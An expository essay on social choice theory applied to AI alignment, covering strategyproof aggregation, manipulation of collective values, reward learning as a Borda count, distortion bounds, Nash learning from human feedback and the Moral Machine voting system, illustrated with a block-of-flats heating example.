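Preventing all such lies can also greatly reduce welfare. In the worst case, any method that prevents them, called a strategyproof method, provably achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k people, which is one ninth for the nine residents. The proof treats learning as a kind of vote. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options. The first does badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and the second does badly if both options are nearly worthless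 to everyone. Most groups are far from this worst case, so the result is a reason to look for methods that work under narrower conditions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a rule that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's weights, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result within those margins. The limit on what anyone can gain by lying shrinks as people answer more questions, roughly halving when the number of answers per person quadruples. A few answers from each resident would therefore give little protection against lying.

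The method also assumes that the agent can adjust each feature independently. This fails for heating, since the agent can't make the flats warmer without raising the gas bill. The residents could avoid this problem by voting on a single temperature, with each person taking the cost into account, but the agent would then learn less about why they disagree.

Another approach is to train a neural network to act as the aggregation rule, with a penalty based on the most anyone could gain by lying about their preferences. An and Du (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the search for the lie that gains the most may miss it, so the rule can seem harder to manipulate in training than it is. They discuss this mainly for auctions, where a bidder's gain is easier to measure than a resident's comfort.

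### Changing who counts and what people want

Someone can manipulate a collective decision without anyone lying, by changing whose preferences are counted. Suppose the landlord declines to renew the leases of the two residents who want 22 and 23 degrees. The median preference of the remaining seven is 19 degrees, which lowers his heating costs. Every remaining resident has answered honestly, and the rule is still strategyproof.

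In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) argues that research on voting has paid too much attention to lying voters and too little to manipulation like the landlord's. He defines manipulation as any action that shifts a group's combined values in the direction the manipulator prefers. A manipulator can change whose values count, how the system measures them or how it combines them. For example, a designer could give a say only to allies, ask loaded questions or draw voting districts to favour one side. Once the system is running, outsiders could keep opponents from taking part, spread disinformation or hack the software.

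Baum's most extreme case is a country that kills its opponents so that an AI system designed to follow the values of everyone alive will follow that country's values. He also argues that such a system would already reflect past killings. The values of Indigenous peoples in the Americas would carry much more weight in any combined total today if the genocide against them had not happened.

It can also be easy to add voters. Conitzer and colleagues point out that people may be able to vote online several times under different names. Baum raises the possibility that AI systems might one day have a vote, in which case someone could win by copying the software thousands of times. In the block of flats, the agent could limit the vote to people named on a lease, but the landlord controls the leases.

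Changing what people want is harder to judge. The landlord could send the residents misleading leaflets about the health benefits of cold bedrooms, or accurate ones about the cost of gas. Either might lower the median. Baum's definition of manipulation covers both, and he stresses that some manipulation is good. His examples are teaching ethics, which changes people's values through argument, and the campaign for women's right to vote, which changed whose values counted.

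A designer therefore needs a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable. Baum argues that this standard can't come from the group's combined values, because those values depend on the influence in question. The residents could vote to stop the landlord from changing the list of voters, but someone would first have to decide whether the piano pupils get a vote and whether the parents can cast one for their baby.

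## How much must each person say before a fair decision is possible?

Suppose an agent asks every resident of two large buildings whether to keep the front door locked or open during the day. In the first building nobody cares, so each resident picks an answer at random. In the second, half the residents badly want the door locked and the other half badly want it open. The vote splits 50–50 in both buildings. The agent can't tell from the totals alone that it may do as it likes in the first building but ought to look for a compromise in the second.

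Asking everyone the same question again would tell the two buildings apart. Everyone in the second building would repeat their answer, while half the residents in the first would change theirs, because two random picks differ half the time. This works only if people decide afresh each time. A resident who doesn't care may repeat last week's answer because she remembers it. That is a good reason to disguise repeated questions, as Boerstler and colleagues did with their kidney patients.

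Any rule that takes inequality into account depends on this difference. Halpern and colleagues compare an option that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both have the same utilitarian sum, but the Nash product favours the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Half the people prefer each option, so asking each person for one comparison gives a 50–50 split, as it would if both options gave everyone 2. An agent with only these answers can't apply the Nash product.

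Answers can split 50–50 even when one option has a higher average utility. Suppose a fifth of the residents prefer a locked door by five points on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the rest prefer an open one by half a point. The first group says "locked" 99 per cent of the time and the second says it 38 per cent of the time, so about half of all answers are "locked". But the average utility of a locked door is 0.6 points higher. This happens because the strong preference is ten times the size of the weak one, but only raises the chance of choosing the preferred option from 62 to 99 per cent.

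Asking each resident twice wouldn't reveal this lead, because 31 per cent would say "locked" both times and another 31 per cent would say "open" both times. Asking a third time would begin to reveal the strong minority, because 24 per cent would say "locked" all three times and 19 per cent would say "open" all three times. Asking what people would give up for a locked door would reveal it more quickly.

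### What one or two comparisons can reveal

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues learn more from each answer by making stronger assumptions. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of features the agent knows, and that everyone's weights have the same overall size, so nobody's preferences are stronger overall than anyone else's. They also assume that people always pick the option they prefer, and that the agent can ask about any combination of features and keep drawing new people from a large population.

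With two features, the method can be pictured on a compass where north means a warmer flat and east means a lower bill. Each resident's weights are an arrow of length 1, and the student's arrow points nearly east. Each question is also a direction. For example, north-west is the question of whether a resident would accept a warmer flat with a higher bill. A resident accepts any change within 90 degrees of their arrow.

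If one resident answered questions in every direction, the changes she accepted would fill a half-circle centred on her arrow. Averaging them cancels the parts to the left and right, which leaves an arrow pointing the same way as hers. Its length is 1/π, or about 0.32, if each refusal counts as zero. The same calculation works for averages over many people, so a thousand residents can answer one question each:

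average weights = π × average of (direction × share who accept it)

Adding more features changes only the constant π. Because utility is a weighted sum, the average weights are enough to find the plan with the highest average utility. In the example of the strong minority, some questions would offer a choice between a locked door and a warm flat, so the average would reflect the preferences of residents who would accept a colder flat to get a locked door.

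One comparison per person doesn't reveal how widely people differ. Suppose half the residents' arrows in one building point north and half point south, while in another building half point east and half point west. Questions pointing north-east and north-west each get a 50–50 split in both buildings. But if every resident answers both questions, and the agent knows which answers came from the same person, it can tell the buildings apart. In the first building, the northerners accept both changes and the southerners refuse both, so the agent learns that warmth divides them. In the second, each resident accepts exactly one change, so the agent learns that cost divides them.

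Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of weights, however complicated it is. One comparison per person already determines every property that changes sign when everyone's weights are reversed, such as the average. Properties that stay the same, such as the spread, can be built by multiplying pairs of the first kind, and two answers from the same person supply these products. Their results for several comparisons also hold when answers are noisy. However, estimating the finer details to the same accuracy takes more people with two comparisons each than with a longer series.

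One answer per person can also distinguish the two buildings if it records how strong the preference is. If the agent asks residents only whether they strongly prefer a warmer flat, half of those in the first building say yes and nobody in the second does. But "strongly" has to mean the same thing to everyone, and the agent must control the size of the change it asks about as well as its direction. Halpern and colleagues describe a related result by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, in which asking people to choose the best of three options reveals almost everything about a population's preferences, again under assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

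These results are encouraging for an agent that serves a city, but less so for one that serves nine neighbours. Eighteen answers are too few to determine a distribution, however well the agent chooses its questions. Even if it learned the distribution, the agent might know that one resident in nine needs daytime quiet without knowing which flat she lives in. Giving everyone an arrow of the same length also rules out the possibility that the retired man has more at stake in every decision than his neighbours do.

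### Rules that need only pairwise totals

An agent can use a rule based on rankings instead of utilities. For each pair of options, the Borda count, the Copeland rule and maximal lotteries need only the share of people who prefer one to the other. If enough people answer, one comparison from each person will supply these shares.

Other familiar rules need more than pairwise totals. In the earlier example, four of the nine residents rank the heating schedules A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, B, A, so A wins under plurality. Suppose instead that three rank them A, B, C and three rank them B, C, A, with one resident each for B, A, C, for C, A, B and for C, B, A. Every pairwise total is the same as before. B still beats A by five votes to four and C by seven to two, and C still beats A by five to four. But B now has the most first choices, so B wins under plurality. An agent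 that has collected only pairwise totals therefore can't tell which schedule wins under plurality, even though that rule uses only each resident's first choice.

Chatbot makers who train a reward model on pooled comparisons also use pairwise totals, usually without naming a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that this training follows the Borda rule under ideal conditions. Anderson and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues later applied it to chatbots.

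The argument is short. Suppose people compare every pair of options equally often, there are unlimited answers, and the model can give each option any score. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means looking for the scores that make the answers most likely. Raising A's score slightly improves the fit if A wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if A wins less often. At the best fit neither change helps, so for every option

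average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

Both averages cover all the options and count an option's comparison with itself as a tie. The predicted win rate rises with an option's score, so an option with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score. An option's average win rate against the others is its Borda points divided by the most points it could get.

In the heating example, the average win rates against the other two schedules are 67 per cent for B, 44 per cent for A and 39 per cent for C. These equal their Borda points (12, 8 and 7) divided by the maximum of 18. B's fitted score is about 0.6 higher than A's, and A's is about 0.15 higher than C's, so the model predicts that people will choose A over C 54 per cent of the time. In fact, only four of the nine residents prefer A to C. The model gets this pair wrong because it gives each schedule a single score, and its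 scores are fitted to match averages across all the pairs.

A small change in how developers prepare the data can change which voting rule the reward model follows. Halpern and colleagues note that if developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the model follows the Copeland rule instead of Borda. This step looks like data cleaning, yet it swaps the last two schedules, making the order B, C, A.

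### Why near-copies change the scores

Pooled reward learning amounts to a Borda count, so it is also sensitive to near-copies of an option. In the earlier heating example, everyone ranked the copies just below the original, but the scores can change even if people are indifferent between the copies. Suppose the software adds three near-copies of schedule A, and residents split evenly between any two versions. A's average win rate rises from 44 to 48 per cent, because A wins half of its new comparisons. C's rises from 39 to 49 per cent, because C beats every version of A by five votes to four. C now scores higher than A, although no resident's preferences have changed.

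This matters for chatbots, which often produce near-identical replies. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of wordings of one answer depends as much on how developers sampled and filtered the replies as on what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues propose a remedy that weights each reply by how much of the space of possible replies it represents. The method picks points at random from that space and assigns each to the nearest reply on the list, so replies in a crowded area get fewer points each and therefore less weight. In the heating example, four versions of A might share the weight that A had alone, which would put A back ahead of C. They prove that the scores stay stable when someone adds a near-copy, as long as people's preferences change gradually between neighbouring replies.

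The method needs a good measure of similarity, and similar wording is a poor guide to similar effects. "Let the courier in" and "Don't let the courier in" differ by one word but have opposite effects. If the software treats them as near-copies, it will give both too little weight in the fit. For heating schedules, the distance in minutes and degrees would work quite well as a measure.

### How a model can overrule everyone

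Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, distinguish two jobs that a reward model does at once: it generalises to new outputs, and it combines the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that researchers had focused almost entirely on generalising. But the two jobs can interfere with each other.

If everybody prefers one option to another, Borda always ranks the preferred option higher, and so does a Bradley-Terry model that can give each option any score. But a model that has to generalise calculates its scores from shared features, so it may be unable to fit every comparison. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry and many similar methods can then rank the option everybody prefers below the other.

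Their proof can be adapted to the heating. Suppose the agent compares today's plan with five others that change the hours of heating and of quiet. Two thirds of residents gain 1 unit of utility from an extra hour of heating and 3 from an extra hour of quiet. The other third live above the boiler, lose 1 unit from an extra hour of heating and don't care about quiet. Each resident compares all 15 pairs of plans and always picks the plan she prefers.

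| Plan | Extra heating (hours) | Extra quiet (hours) | Utility for two thirds | Utility for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.93 |
| Long, with six minutes less heating | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.51 |
| Medium, with six minutes less heating | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| Today's plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Swap | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | **−0.04** |

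The swap gives up six minutes of heating for three more minutes of quiet. Every resident prefers it to today's plan, but the model scores it lower. The best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for heating and 0.09 for quiet. Most of the comparisons involve large differences in heating. These comparisons largely determine the fit, so the model scores the swap mainly as a loss of heating.

The failure comes from scoring all six plans with only two weights. The residents answered every question, so missing answers didn't cause it. Sparse data cause it indirectly, because designers who can't ask about every option have to rely on features the options share.

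The residents don't lose much here. Dai and Fleisig suggest a version of unanimity that applies only when everyone's preference exceeds some minimum size, and the tiny gains from the swap might well fall below it. But Halpern and colleagues warn that training can magnify small errors in the scores. If training pushes a policy hard towards high scores, the policy can choose one output far more often than another whose score is only slightly lower.

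More complicated formulas don't necessarily help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports a result by Hollender and Kraiczy that scores based on squares, products and other limited powers of the features can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy also found that unanimity is restored if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between options equally. In the flats, the agent would have to ask as often about small trades between heating and quiet as about large increases in both. Nasipuri and colleagues also found a mistake in the 2024 proof, but it concerns one set of weights and is easy to correct.

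Ge and colleagues (2024) propose a different remedy, a rule that fills the ranking from the top. From the options that the features allow in each place, it chooses the one with the most pairwise majority wins. It never ranks an option above one that everybody prefers to it. The rule requires only the winner of each pairwise contest and which contests are unanimous, so an agent could estimate these by sampling. However, it assumes that each person's ranking fits the features, and a resident's ranking wouldn't if they cared about something missing from the list.

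### How much welfare can a rule lose?

An agent that can't tell from people's comparisons which option is best on average can still choose a rule that limits how far the result falls short of the best. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this shortfall by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility a rule achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the best option could have given people twice the average utility they got under the rule.

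The paper gives every option a utility between 0 and 1 for each person and assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. Answers are nearly random when β is close to 0, but when β is large, people almost always choose the option they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly. The paper calls β the temperature, although a higher β means less noise.

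With one comparison from each person, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e⁻ᵝ) / (1 − e⁻ᵝ)

when there are many options, even if the number of people is unlimited. Maximal lotteries achieve exactly this figure. For Borda, and so for ordinary reward learning, the best proven upper limit is its square.

| β | Chance of choosing a perfect option over a worthless one | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Proven upper limit for Borda |
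|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

Borda's true worst-case distortion lies between the values in the last two columns. For large β, it is at least about β, which is roughly twice the distortion of maximal lotteries.

More reliable answers make the guarantee worse because they reveal less about how strongly people feel. People with weak preferences contradict themselves more often, but if answers were perfectly reliable, a resident who slightly prefers a locked door would answer exactly like one who is terrified of burglars.

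The worst case resembles the example of the strong minority. Suppose there are a hundred plans for a building. A fifth of the residents give one special plan a utility of 1 and the rest 0, and the other four fifths give the special plan 0 and every other plan 0.1. The special plan has an average utility of 0.2, and each of the others has 0.08. If β is 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50–50, so choosing from the totals alone amounts to guessing and will usually miss the special plan. The ratio of 0.2 to 0.08 is 2.5, close to the 2.53 in the table.

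This is consistent with the result that one comparison per person can identify the best option on average. That result assumes known features and preferences of the same overall size for everyone, while Gölz and colleagues allow any pattern of utilities between 0 and 1. An agent can learn about one plan from answers about another only if it knows how a plan's effects depend on its features.

Asking each person more questions may not help. The same lower limit on distortion applies to Borda and maximal lotteries no matter how many comparisons each person makes, because these rules add up wins without tracking which answers came from the same person. A rule that linked each person's answers might identify the special plan, since the plan's supporters would choose it repeatedly.

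### Training a policy without scores

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies the idea behind maximal lotteries to training. It replaces the reward model's scores with a game between two policies, in which the policy whose output people are more likely to prefer has the advantage. The goal is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In practice, developers approximate such a policy by training it against versions of itself, using a model of people's pairwise preferences to compare the outputs.

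If the policy can choose freely from a fixed list, the result is a maximal lottery. Exact copies of an option don't affect it, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can.

Nash learning has a larger advantage over ordinary reward learning when the policy is constrained. Developers usually keep a chatbot's policy close to the starting model's, so that training doesn't make the chatbot behave strangely. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this constraint, measured against the best policy that also meets it. Under the same constraint, the distortion of ordinary reward learning can grow exponentially with β.

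A reward model may be accurate about options the policy can't use and inaccurate about the ones it can. Suppose residents of a large building compare plans, and almost every comparison is between some plan and a new boiler, which 97 per cent of them would love but the agent can't install. The agent can only run the heating for longer or heat the rooftop greenhouse. The 97 per cent give longer heating a utility of 0.2 and the greenhouse 0. The remaining 3 per cent care only about the greenhouse and give it 1.

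If β is 5, the greenhouse beats the boiler in 3.6 per cent of comparisons and longer heating beats the boiler in 3.2 per cent. The reward model therefore gives the greenhouse the higher score, and an agent that follows the scores heats the greenhouse. Average utility is then 0.03, whereas longer heating would have given 0.19. People would choose longer heating over the greenhouse in 71 per cent of direct comparisons, but hardly anyone was asked to make one. Nash learning would use those few direct comparisons, because they are the only ones between plans that the agent can carry out, but it would still need enough of them to estimate the 71 per cent reliably.

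### From proofs to real preferences

These limits all describe ideal conditions and worst cases. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can choose the best response to each prompt separately, so their analysis leaves out the problem of generalising between prompts. Ge and colleagues stress that their 2024 results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training methods. Neither the proofs nor the examples show how often a trained system fails in these ways.

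The kidney studies, in which people repeated their answers to the easiest questions about 99 per cent of the time, give a rough idea of how large β might be. If those answers reflected the strongest preferences anyone could have, β would be about 4.6, and no rule using one comparison per person could guarantee a distortion below 2.3. The actual loss might be far smaller, because real preferences are unlikely to form the worst possible pattern.

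An experiment with coffee found much smaller losses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, then used held-out ratings to measure how well different methods served each group. For the group that Nash learning served worst, distortion averaged 1.28, so the best fixed choice for that group would have given its members 28 per cent more utility. A method that accounted for people's groups reduced the figure to 1.08.

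The improvement came from serving different coffees to different groups. In theory, the loss almost disappears if the members of each group share a favourite, even when the groups overlap. A chatbot with user accounts or an agent that controls separate radiators could work this way. Grouping people wouldn't help with a decision that has to be the same for everybody, such as whether to lock the front door. Choosing from four coffees is also much simpler than training a language model, and because the comparisons were simulated, we can't tell from them how people's real answers would have affected the result.

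Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method for fitting scores on Machine Deliberation, a dataset that records who gave each answer. The method searches for weights consistent with unanimous and majority preferences, allowing small corrections to individual options' scores during fitting. It then scores new options using only the weights. It produced 16 per cent fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with the same kind of features. This is a useful improvement on real disagreements, but the violation count measures ranking errors, not whether a system trained on the scores would treat people better.

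Protecting particular people takes still more data. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total utility while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and applies the approach to real preferences about kidneys, food donations, chatbot replies and trolley problems. To protect the night nurse this way, the agent needs a reasonable estimate of her own weights. In the tests by Barreto and colleagues, getting such an estimate took between ten and thirty answers from each simulated newcomer, even after the model had learned the relevant features from other people.

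## Can models of a million voters decide for a driverless car?

Noothigattu and colleagues used the Moral Machine answers to build a system in which models of 1.3 million people vote on the outcome of an accident. They intend it for emergencies in which a car can't avoid killing someone and the law doesn't settle what the car should do.

### Four steps from answers to a decision

The system starts with pairwise comparisons from the Moral Machine website, which showed each visitor 13 dilemmas per session. In each dilemma, a car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice one of two groups. In one, the pedestrians included a female doctor and a cat crossing on a green light, and the passengers included a girl and two elderly people. Twenty-three features describe each outcome: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of each of 20 kinds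 of character (such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs), and the total number of victims.

The second step fits a voter model to each person's answers, which gives every visitor a set of 23 weights. The third step averages these weights across all visitors to produce a single summary model. The researchers would have preferred a summary that reproduced the mix of rankings among the voters, but they found no straightforward way to compute one. They instead chose the summary whose scores come closest to the voters' average scores.

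In the fourth step, which happens in the car, the system treats the summary model as a population of imaginary voters who share the same weights and differ only through random noise. It applies a voting rule to their rankings of the outcomes the car can still bring about. In practice, the car only has to score each outcome with the 23 average weights and choose the one that scores highest.

### Why the voting rules agree

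This shortcut works because of a relation the researchers call swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking that puts A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped.

Of the nine residents, four ranked the heating schedules A, B, C, three ranked them B, C, A, and two ranked them C, B, A. B swap-dominates C, because B, C, A is more common than C, B, A, and A, B, C is more common than A, C, B. But B doesn't swap-dominate A, because four residents chose A, B, C and nobody chose B, A, C. A doesn't swap-dominate B either, because three residents chose B, C, A and nobody chose A, C, B. Reasonable rules can therefore disagree about A and B, as plurality and Borda did.

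If one option swap-dominates all the others, it wins, possibly in a tie, under every rule in a large family that includes plurality, Borda and Copeland. These rules treat all voters alike and are neutral, meaning they treat all options alike. They are also monotonic, meaning that moving a winning option up someone's ranking never makes it lose or lets a losing option win.

To see why, suppose that A swap-dominates B, but a monotonic and neutral rule picks B and not A. Wherever a ranking with A above B is more common than the same ranking with A and B exchanged, we exchange A and B in the surplus copies. This moves B up and A down, so by monotonicity B still wins and A still loses. But the new set of rankings is the old one with A and B exchanged throughout, so by neutrality the rule must now pick A, which is a contradiction.

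In the summary model, the option with the highest average score always swap-dominates the rest. Suppose swerving has a higher average score than staying on course, and after adding noise one has a total of 5 and the other 3. Since the noise has the same distribution for both, the 5 is more likely to belong to swerving. Any ranking with swerving above staying is therefore more common than the same ranking with the two swapped.

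The designer doesn't have to choose between these rules, and the car can decide quickly. With ten outcomes, a direct vote would involve 3,628,800 possible rankings, while the shortcut takes 23 multiplications per outcome. The car also stores 23 weights instead of about 30 million.

Another theorem in the paper shows that under the summary model, removing losing options never changes the winner chosen by Borda or Copeland, because the model gives each option the same score whatever else is on the list. For voters in general, removing losing options can change the winner. The near-copies of schedule A lost, but adding them switched the Borda winner from B to A.

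### The disagreement that averaging removes

The rules agree because the imaginary voters, unlike real ones, all have the same weights. Suppose two of three people score swerving one point above staying, and the third scores it three points below. On average, staying is ahead by a third of a point, so the car stays on course. The summary model predicts that 37 per cent of people would choose to swerve, but the three separate models predict 56 per cent on average, so a majority vote among them would make the car swerve.

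Averaging the voters' weights gives the same result as adding up their scores, so the system is as much a utilitarian sum as a vote. A strong preference can outweigh two weak ones, which many people would accept if the scores measured strength the same way for everyone. But each voter's scores are scaled relative to the noise in their own answers, so someone who answers very consistently gets larger weights even if they care no more than anyone else.

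The small number of answers makes this worse. If a set of weights predicts all 14 of a voter's answers correctly, doubling every weight fits those answers even better, and so does doubling them again. The answers alone therefore set no upper limit on the weights, and how much the voter counts in the average depends partly on how the software keeps the weights from growing.

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with a few models instead of one. That would preserve more of the disagreement, but the swap-dominance theorem would no longer apply, so the designer would have to choose a voting rule. The car would also need a fast way to apply that rule.

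### How often the average matches a vote

The researchers tested the voter models and the averaging separately, at first on simulated people. With 20 weights per voter, close to the real system's 23, the fitted models chose the right winner in 74.6 per cent of tests after 30 comparisons and in 88.2 per cent after 100. With ten weights, they chose correctly in 84.3 per cent of tests after 30 comparisons. The real voters made only about 14 comparisons each.

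To test the averaging alone, they gave the system the simulated voters' true weights and checked how often the summary model picked the same winner from five options as a Borda count over the voters' separate models. Agreement rose to 93.9 per cent as the number of voters increased. It reached 96.2 per cent with three options, and 94.7 per cent with 20 weights instead of ten. However, the simulated voters' weights were all scattered around a common centre, so the test didn't include a population split into opposing camps, where averaging is most likely to go wrong.

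They ran a similar test on the models of real Moral Machine users, with 3,000 test dilemmas. Applying Borda to all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they repeatedly drew a voter at random and generated a ranking from that voter's model. The summary model picked the same winner as Borda 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. The result with ten options is more impressive, because random guessing would have matched Borda only a tenth of the time, compared with half the time with two.

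These figures show that averaging loses little compared with a vote among the models. Because both sides of the comparison use the same models, it doesn't test whether the models predict what people would choose. Nobody knows how all 1.3 million people would have voted on the same dilemma, so the researchers had no real group decision to compare with. Researchers can test predictions of individual answers by holding some of those answers back, as Kim and colleagues later did with their hierarchical model.

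Better predictions wouldn't solve the problems with the features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that it is contentious to consider gender or profession when deciding who lives. They also point out that the descriptions leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. A real car might have to choose between a 10 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian and a 60 per cent risk of breaking a passenger's leg, but the Moral Machine included no choices like this. The researchers hope to add ethical and legal principles over time. The car would then use the vote only when no principle settled the matter.

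### What happens to a minority of 30 per cent

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what averaging does when a population is divided. They assume two groups, with everyone in a group having the same weights. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1, like the residents' arrows on the compass in the previous section. They also assume the differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The groups then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their arrows divided by 180 degrees.

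Suppose 70 per cent of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30 per cent care only about sparing people who obey the law. The two arrows are at right angles, so the groups disagree on half of all dilemmas. The average weights are 0.7 for lives and 0.3 for legality. When the groups disagree, the minority wins only if the difference in legality is more than 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.3 times the difference in lives, with both measured on the model's scales. To find how often this happens, divide the angle between the average and the majority by the angle between the two groups:

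23.2° / 90° = 26 per cent

The minority does worse if its preferences are more strongly opposed to the majority's. When the two arrows are 150 degrees apart, the average is only 18.8 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins 18.8 / 150 = 12.5 per cent of disagreements. Most of the minority's arrow points against the majority's, which shortens the average without turning it, and only the average's direction affects the car's choices. The table applies the same calculation to four angles.

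| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Disagreements the minority wins | All dilemmas decided as the minority wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Feffer and colleagues compare these figures with the minority's 30 per cent share of the population. A majority vote on each dilemma would give the minority even less, because the 70 per cent would win every disagreement. Averaging also lets the minority win the cases where legality differs most relative to lives, which are arguably the ones it should win. Their criticism shows that averaging isn't proportional, but it isn't a reason to prefer majority voting.

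It is also unclear how well the two-group model describes Moral Machine users. If they were split at right angles in this way, the average would contradict the majority in about 13 per cent of two-option dilemmas. In the test by Noothigattu and colleagues, the average and the majority differed in only 1.8 per cent. This suggests that the real voter models are less divided, although noise in the models or the choice of test dilemmas might also explain the low figure. Feffer and colleagues made the groups uniform to keep the analysis simple, and expect similar problems when people within a group differ.

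### Answering to sway the average

So far both groups have reported their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues also consider what happens if people can report any weights they like, as long as the arrow still has length 1.

In the 90-degree case, the majority can pretend to dislike sparing people who obey the law. It reports a weight of 0.90 on lives and −0.43 on legality, while the minority honestly reports 0 and 1. The average weight on legality is then 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is almost zero. Only lives count, so the majority wins every disagreement. The minority can't improve on this by lying.

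This is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disagreement in any such equilibrium where each side settles on a single report. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can find a report that brings the average back to the majority's true preferences.

For a minority of 30 per cent, an equilibrium of this kind exists only if the angle between the groups is less than about 154.6 degrees. If the groups are more opposed than that, one or the other can always do better by changing its report. The system's decisions would then depend on which group had last changed its report.

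Lying can help the minority if the majority is honest. At 150 degrees, the right lie raises the share of disagreements decided in the minority's favour from 12.5 to about 17 per cent. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of a group don't have to coordinate if each knows how large the groups are and which way the average points.

Visitors seem unlikely to have exaggerated their preferences in the existing data, because each had less than a millionth of the say and most probably didn't expect a car ever to use their answers. If manufacturers adopted such a system and kept collecting answers, an association of car owners could ask its members to exaggerate how much they care about passengers. Organising such a campaign would be easier than getting a million people to work out separately how to influence the result.

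### Medians and randomly chosen voters

One alternative is to take the median of each weight instead of the average. This stops individuals from gaining by lying, though a group that lies together can sometimes gain. But the median is worse for the minority. Since 70 per cent of people report a weight of 1 on lives and 0 on legality, these are the medians, and the majority wins every disagreement even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to everyone's weights, gives the same result here, and individuals can sometimes gain by lying under it.

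Another option is to follow one randomly chosen person, a strategyproof rule known as random dictatorship. The minority then has a 30 per cent chance of winning any disagreement. Feffer and colleagues show that the rule solves the problems they found with averaging, but they note that economists have called it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked.

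The effect would depend on how often the system picks someone. If it picked one person for every car on the road, the minority would have a 30 per cent chance of winning every disagreement and a 70 per cent chance of losing them all. If it picked a new person for each accident, the minority would win about 30 per cent of disagreements, but two identical accidents could kill different people. It would also follow the minority as often when many more people would die for a trivial difference in legality as when few more would die for a large one. For decisions about who dies, ignoring the stakes in this way seems a worse fault than the average's lack of proportionality.

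Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula alone can reconcile conflicting values. They suggest combining voting with discussion among the people affected. A website that strangers visit for a few minutes doesn't provide that discussion.

### Countries that can veto a policy

A regulator might want to know which driving policies a society would tolerate and let manufacturers choose among them. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for this kind of decision, which it calls collective consent. Each voter gives a utility for each option and says which options are acceptable. The rule can then permit any number of options, including all or none.

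They give three reasons for refusing an option: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a united minority, or a clearly better option is available. Their main rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, deals with the first two. A group can block an option if every member finds it unacceptable and

size of the group / number of voters who accept the option > 1 − share of options that every member prefers to it

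Suppose there are 100 policies, and 100 of 137 countries accept one of them. Twenty countries that reject it can block it if they all prefer the same 81 or more policies to it, because 20 is 20% of the number that accept it, and the remaining policies are at most 19% of the total. If only 70 countries accepted it, the 20 would need to agree on only 72 policies they prefer. If more countries reject a policy than accept it, those that reject it can block it.

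A second stage compares the remaining policies in pairs to find those that are clearly better. A country supports policy A over policy B if it accepts only A, or if it rejects both but prefers A. The rule keeps a policy if a chain of wins or ties links it to every other remaining policy. If at least one policy is acceptable to every country, only policies that every country accepts survive this stage.

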